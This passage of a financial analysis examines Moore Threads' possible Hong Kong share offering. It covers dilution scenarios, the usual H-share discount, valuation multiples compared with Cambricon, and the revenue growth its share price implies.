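The Treasury also has a list of Chinese companies, including SMIC, whose shares Americans may not buy even on an exchange. If Washington added Moore Threads to the list, Americans could no longer buy its shares and the price would probably fall. Some investors will want a lower price because of that risk.

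### How much of the company new investors would get

The number of new shares depends on how much Moore Threads raises and at what price. The table assumes it raises $1 billion and issues no other shares. A discount means it sells H-shares below the A-share price.

| A-share price | New shares, no discount | New investors' stake, no discount | New investors' stake, 20% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
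| 597.90 yuan (7 August) | 11.2 million | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 400 yuan (8 September) | 16.7 million | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| 305 yuan (27 November) | 21.9 million | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| 266.58 yuan (23 November) | 25.0 million | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Owning a smaller percentage does not by itself make a shareholder poorer. If the new shares sold at 305 yuan, with no discount, existing shareholders would own 95.6% of a company with an extra 6.67 billion yuan in the bank, and each share would be worth the same as before.

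Existing shareholders would lose money because of the discount. At a 20% discount, the company would issue 27.3 million shares at 244 yuan each. If the market valued the business at 143.4 billion yuan before the sale, it should be worth about 150 billion afterwards, or 301.7 yuan for each of the 497.4 million shares. Existing shareholders would lose about 3.3 yuan a share, or 1.1%, which is less than Moore Threads' price often moves in a day.

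The sale would hardly change who controls the company. If the new shares were sold without a discount, the combined stake of Zhang, the founder, and his holding companies would fall from 30.9% to about 29.5%. The largest outside shareholder owns just over 4%.

Repeated offerings would matter more than this one. If Moore Threads covered its entire operating outflow by selling shares at 305 yuan, it would have to issue about 3.3% more shares every year. In April 2026 its board also proposed changing the company's articles so that shareholders could authorise the board to issue up to 50% more shares within three years. The Hong Kong offering may not be the last, although the proposal does not mean the board plans to issue that many shares.

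### Why H-shares are often cheaper

H-shares often cost less than A-shares in the same company. The gap can last because investors can't buy the cheaper share, convert it and sell it at the higher price.

The gap also reflects different buyers. Mainland investors have limited access to foreign shares, so those who want an AI chip company compete for the few domestic ones. An international fund in Hong Kong can buy Nvidia or TSMC instead, and may want a lower price because of the risk of US sanctions. Companies also usually sell new shares a little below the market price to attract large orders.

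In the chip industry, for example, SMIC's Hong Kong shares were much cheaper than its Shanghai shares throughout 2025. CATL is a well-known exception. Its H-shares rose above the price of its A-shares soon after they began trading in May 2025, partly because international demand was strong and the company had issued relatively few of them.

Moore Threads looks more like SMIC than CATL, which was a very profitable world leader when it listed. Moore Threads has barely begun to make a profit and sells mostly in China. Hong Kong investors can already buy shares in its rivals Biren and Iluvatar. A small offering could still push the price up if many investors wanted the shares. The 20% discount assumed in the calculation above is reasonable, but the real figure could be quite different.

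Rivals' share prices have also weakened. By mid-September, Biren had fallen nearly 40% from its peak, and MetaX had traded more than 40% below its high for the year, according to 聯合新聞網. Moore Threads had fallen further, to 62% below its own peak. Investors had evidently become less keen on the whole group.

### What the share price assumes

Moore Threads' profits are too small to be much help in valuing it. At 305 yuan a share, the company is worth more than 700 times its annualized third-quarter profit. Investors therefore often compare its market value with its revenue.

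On 7 August Moore Threads' market value was 281 billion yuan, about 111 times revenue for the twelve months to June. By 27 November it was about 143 billion yuan, or 36 times revenue for the twelve months to September. This multiple of revenue fell by more than the share price because revenue grew 58% between the two periods. Simply Wall St, an investment data site, gives a multiple of 39.5 based on a market value of 158.4 billion yuan, or about 337 yuan a share.

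Cambricon was cheaper relative to its sales in August. Its shares closed at 1,124 yuan on 10 August, according to Zheng (2026) in *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*. They had peaked at 1,620 yuan in June, when the company's value passed 1 trillion yuan. Those figures imply at least 617 million shares, so the company was worth at least 694 billion yuan on 10 August, or about 58 times its annualised first-half revenue.

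At that morning's price of 587 yuan a share, Moore Threads was valued at about 79 times its annualized revenue (first-half revenue doubled). At Cambricon's multiple, the shares would have been worth about 428 yuan each. Investors were paying more for each yuan of Moore Threads' sales even though Cambricon was already highly profitable, so they must have expected Moore Threads to grow much faster.

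A simple calculation shows how much growth each price requires. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and in five years the shares will be worth ten times annual revenue. Ten times revenue would be about 26 times profit if Moore Threads reached Cambricon's present profit margin of 39%. The calculation leaves out new shares and dividends, which Moore Threads can't pay yet because of its accumulated losses.

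| | 7 August | 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | 281 billion yuan | 143 billion yuan |
| Revenue over the previous twelve months | 2.54 billion yuan | 4.01 billion yuan |
| Market value divided by revenue | 111 | 36 |
| Annual revenue needed in five years | 45 billion yuan | 23 billion yuan |
| Growth needed each year | 78% | 42% |

Optimists can point to a forecast in Moore Threads' annual report, in which the consultancy Frost & Sullivan expects Chinese spending on AI chips to grow 54% a year between 2025 and 2029, to about 1.3 trillion yuan. At the November price, Moore Threads could grow more slowly than that and still give investors their 10%. If it kept pace with the market for five years, its revenue would reach about 35 billion yuan and shareholders would earn about 19% a year. Nvidia's absence and the planned JD cluster make such growth possible, and revenue in the first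 nine months of 2026 more than quadrupled from a year earlier.

The August price was very hard to justify. Moore Threads would have had to grow much faster than its market was forecast to for five years, while competing with Huawei and Cambricon for the same factories.

There are good reasons for pessimism about the shares even at 305 yuan. The forecast depends on somebody being able to make all those chips, but SMIC expects shortages until at least mid-2028. Moore Threads' gross margin has fallen to about 50%, and cluster sales may keep it there. If investors paid only five times revenue, sales would have to grow 63% a year to give the same return. If sales grew 30% a year, which would still be fast, the shares would be worth about the same in five years as they were in late November.

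Moore Threads also differs from Cambricon in cash flow. In the third quarter, Cambricon's operations used only 84 million yuan while it was building up inventory, according to Yesky. Moore Threads' operations used 1.14 billion yuan on less than half the revenue. The November price is much easier to defend than the August one, but it still depends on Moore Threads getting far more chips made and being paid for them before it has to sell many more shares.
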